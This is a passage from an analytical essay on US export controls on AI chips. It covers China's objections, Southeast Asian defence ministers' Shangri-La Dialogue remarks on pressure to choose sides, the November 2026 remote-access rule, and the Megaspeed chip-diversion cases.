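The length of the list is weaker evidence than Chinese officials suggest. Commerce lengthened it in 2023 partly because Nvidia had designed a chip to fall just outside it, and any government that wanted its rule to work would have done something similar. A more useful test is whether each addition has a military use that the existing rules missed. High-bandwidth memory meets that test easily because AI processors depend on it. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia told investors was covered by the 2023 revision, is more doubtful because Nvidia sold it as a graphics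 card for video games. But the card scored above 4,800, and a laboratory could put several in one machine.

China's objection is stronger when the buyers are civilian. A rule aimed only at the PLA would give a hospital or university some way to prove that it was harmless, such as accepting inspections. The 2022 controls carried a presumption of denial, which left most Chinese applicants no such route. The US Commerce Department argues that a Chinese company cannot refuse its own government, so neither its promises nor a yearly inspection would be worth much. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any useful technology from any Chinese company. Beijing's own export restrictions have been no gentler on civilians. In May 2025, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

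Washington damages its position most by using the controls in bargaining. In July 2025 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the limit on Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. Washington lifted the software restrictions the same month as part of a deal that included rare earths. In November it suspended its new rule on subsidiaries for a year, while China suspended its October controls. If the H20 endangered American forces in April, Chinese magnet shipments did not reduce that danger by July. A defender of the policy could reply that American weapons makers need those magnets, so Washington was trading one security interest for another, as governments do in arms control. That argument does not justify the government's requests for shares of Nvidia's revenue.

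But Washington's willingness to bargain also weakens China's claim that the controls are meant to contain it. A government determined to contain China would not sell it the H200 at any price, and since mid-2025 Washington has traded away several restrictions that containment would have required. The evidence for containment is stronger for the Biden years, when officials spoke openly of keeping a lead and applied a presumption of denial to civilian buyers' license applications. Under Trump, the controls on China have worked more like leverage, at least until the new limits on rented compute in November 2026.

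## Southeast Asian concerns about being forced to choose

Export controls also affect companies in countries that had no part in writing them, and Southeast Asia has more at stake than most regions. China is ASEAN's largest trading partner, but many members rely on the United States for military cooperation. Hegseth (2026), in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*, described Singapore as a vital hub for American logistics and rotating deployments. He also praised growing defence ties with the Philippines, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam.

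The chip industry connects the region to both the United States and China. Malaysia handles about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging, the final steps before a processor goes into a machine. Data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, run on Nvidia processors and rent much of their compute to Chinese companies. A single business can therefore depend on both American chips and Chinese customers.

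Southeast Asian officials fear pressure to side with either the United States or China. At the Dialogue, they have mostly discussed this in terms of diplomatic and military alignment. The clearest exception is a 2024 speech by Singapore's defence minister.

### Ng Eng Hen's two warnings

Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, spoke in the closing plenary in both 2023 and 2024. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2023) acknowledged that Washington and Beijing had each said they did not want ASEAN countries to take sides, but he feared that worsening US-China relations would "inevitably force difficult choices upon our individual states".

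His main worry that year was an accident between the two armed forces. He pointed out that the American and Chinese defence ministers had not visited each other's countries since 2018, and that ships and planes had passed within metres of each other as recently as the day before. He did not mention chips or export controls.

When Ng discussed trade, he described a region with overlapping economic groups. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership. The United States does not, but it had launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which had 14 participants. Singapore had joined both, so countries do not have to choose between rival groups as long as neither excludes the other's members.

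A year later he addressed technology restrictions directly. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2024) said that a "de facto trade war" had begun. He cited the American phrase "small yard, high fence" and observed that "the yard has grown larger", although American leaders denied wanting to decouple. He thought it unclear how anyone could fence off the sensitive areas "without significant disruption to global trade".

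The October 2023 revision of the chip rules supports Ng's point about the yard. He also predicted disruption to trade, but did not estimate how much. Worldwide chip sales rose by about 19% in 2024, so the controls did not stop the trade from growing, though particular companies may still have had losses.

Unlike Dong Jun that morning, Ng complained about both American and Chinese restrictions. He treated China's ban on exporting magnet technology as retaliation, and noted that China produced 60% of the world's rare earths. He wanted the two governments to resume the economic talks they had suspended in 2018.

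### Where Southeast Asian governments differ

Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's defence minister and president-elect, was asked in 2024 whether countries felt pressure to pick sides. According to Mothership (2024), he restated Indonesia's policy of non-alignment and said that real security came from "very good relations between our immediate neighbours". He was convinced that the two powers could coexist. His answer was about alignment in general, and he seemed less anxious than Ng did in his speeches, perhaps because Indonesia is much larger than Singapore and less dependent on trade.

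Indonesian officials said much less the next year. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia’s silence at Shangri-La Dialogue raises questions* (2025) described speculation that Jakarta either wanted to avoid offending the major powers or had no coherent position. Silence can be a way of refusing to choose, but it leaves other governments with little information about Indonesia's position.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, rejected pressure to choose sides when he spoke in 2025 as chair of ASEAN, CGTN reported. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and had reason to highlight that part of his speech, but the position matches Malaysia's long-standing policy.

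Chan Chun Sing, who had succeeded Ng, made a similar argument the next day. In MINDEF's official summary, *Southeast Asia's Engagement of the US, China and Others a Geostrategic Necessity* (2025), he calls China's presence in the region a "reality" and American engagement a "policy", which implies that only the American role could end. Chan added that if Southeast Asians had to choose, they should choose "the side of principles". He mentioned economic competition but did not single out technology.

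Chan (2026) returned to the subject in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, saying that countries which pulled their own weight could avoid "the false choice of having to pick sides". He warned of governments "weaponising economic leverage", which could equally describe chip controls, mineral controls or tariffs. His remarks on AI were about preventing uncontrollable weapons and did not address who may buy the hardware.

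A questioner then cited a Singapore think tank's poll, which reportedly found that Southeast Asians trusted the United States more than China, but that more than half would pick China if they had to choose. Mothership's *Not pro or anti US or China, but pro Asean* (2026) reports that Chan drew applause for replying that Singapore was neither for nor against either power. If the questioner described the poll correctly, an American policy that forced a choice could easily backfire.

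The Philippines has moved closest to Washington. It is a treaty ally, its coast guard regularly clashes with China's, and it gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023. Even so, President Marcos told the 2024 Dialogue that both powers were important to the region and that it was never a matter of choosing between them. In the transcript on his website, PBBM's *Question and Answer Session at the 21st IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), the first questioner remarks on how often Marcos had mentioned "ASEAN centrality", the principle that ASEAN should lead the region's diplomacy. Vietnam also has disputes with China at sea, but its defence policy rules out military alliances and siding with one country against another.

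### The American reply

American officials say they do not ask countries to choose. Pete Hegseth told the 2025 Dialogue that the United States had not come to pressure others to adopt its "politics or ideology", according to OPB's *Hegseth says the U.S. will reposition military amid threat from China* (2025). He accepted that geography made Asian countries rely on China economically while they sought defence cooperation with Washington, but told them to "beware the leverage" this gave the Chinese Communist Party. "Economic dependence on China only deepens their malign influence", he said, and it complicated defence decisions in times of tension.

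Hegseth's warning applied to the existing economic policy of countries whose largest trading partner is China, although he did not tell anyone to stop trading with it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Hegseth’s ‘Tough Love’ Speech Pulls Back Curtain on U.S.’s Asia Policy* describes the remark as implicit criticism of ASEAN and notes that his friendly overtures were badly at odds with American tariffs. Two months earlier, President Trump had announced a 46% tariff on Vietnam, which he then paused.

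In a 2025 RSIS commentary, the American analyst Zack Cooper thought the region would come to see the speech as broadly reassuring. He also described the common criticism that American strategy offers military cooperation without the trade policy Southeast Asian governments want most. Following advice to depend less on China costs these countries a great deal if the United States offers no larger market in exchange.

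Hegseth did not repeat the warning in 2026. He said that nations should "retain the freedom to make their own choices" and promised to work with each according to its political and economic realities. He offered "model allies" faster arms sales and more intelligence sharing, but the condition was higher defence spending, not less trade with China.

### The rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department filed a new chip rule affecting four of the largest economies in ASEAN on 16 November 2026, more than five months after that year's Dialogue.

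News reports differed on whether the rule was in force. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, wrote that the United States had "proposed" tighter controls, while a second version of the same *Fortune* headline said Washington was rolling them out. The second version was right, because Commerce issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials consider public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Companies must comply in the meantime, although Commerce could still revise the rule.

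The rule has two main parts. One requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on to someone who could not legally get them. The other applies to data centres worldwide that rent large amounts of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

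| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's data centre in Johor | Yes, whoever its customers are |
| An American company's data centre in Johor, without large Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| A data centre in any country that rents compute above the limit to Chinese companies | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| The same data centre, if the Chinese companies use it only for product or video recommendations | Not under the rental rule |

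The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would have totalled about 32 million. Data centres whose rentals to Chinese companies already reach the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives military reasons such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. It also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

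### Megaspeed and the diversion cases

When the rule appeared, news coverage centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company. Ang reported allegations that Megaspeed had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing.

The investigation began long before the rule. American officials say they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together that month. Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role.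 They are still investigating the company and six other people.

Indonesian officials also searched a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks without processors. This suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went.

On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's stated reason, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, and notes that the department did not say any diversion had taken place.

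American prosecutors have made more specific allegations in another case. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that in March they announced the arrest of three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. They accuse the three of sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian front company. That is more than fifteen times the value of the smuggling network the Justice Department described in December 2025. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

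These cases give Washington good reason to worry about shipments through the region. They do less to justify requiring licences from every local buyer in four countries, since nobody has accused most of those buyers of wrongdoing. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that American agencies gave it little help with its investigations despite repeated requests.

Singapore responded cooperatively to the rule in public. On the day Commerce filed it, the government called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said the next day that Singapore would seek "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to Ng Wei Kai (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions*. She saw a strong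 basis for further cooperation with Washington.

The other governments were also restrained. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule, and Malaysia was already checking whether companies had re-exported chips. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to become a transit hub for these goods and would examine data centres more closely. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to the region's reputation and AI plans.

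### Complying with a rule or choosing a side

A Singaporean company can apply for an American licence and meet its requirements without Singapore choosing a side, because the government can still trade with China, buy Chinese equipment and invite PLA officers to the Dialogue. Singapore's government has long held that it need not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police have been investigating false declarations, which are an offence under Singapore's own law.

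Alignment with the United States also does not keep a country off the list. Thailand, a US treaty ally, and Singapore, which hosts US ships, are both on it. The Philippines is not on the list, but it has far fewer data centres than Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department seems to have chosen countries based on where the chips were going rather than how each government behaves towards Beijing.

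The rule does force a choice on some companies. If Commerce refuses a licence, a data centre must give up either its new American chips or its large Chinese customers. The exemption for American companies makes this harder to accept, because a Malaysian operator needs a licence that an American competitor next door may not need. Washington has also put some of the burden of enforcement on governments by threatening countries that tolerate evasion, although it has not asked them to cut other ties with China.

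A 2025 episode involving Malaysia is better evidence of a forced choice. In May the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export controls. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks within a day. Her office gave no reason, so American pressure is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Under such a policy, a country that cannot get enough Nvidia chips also takes a risk if it buys the Chinese alternative.

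In October Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States, promising to align with American export controls and, in some circumstances, to match American trade restrictions on other countries. This goes well beyond a licence requirement because it binds the government's own policy. China's commerce ministry objected to the agreement. In April it had threatened to retaliate against any country that made a deal with Washington at China's expense.
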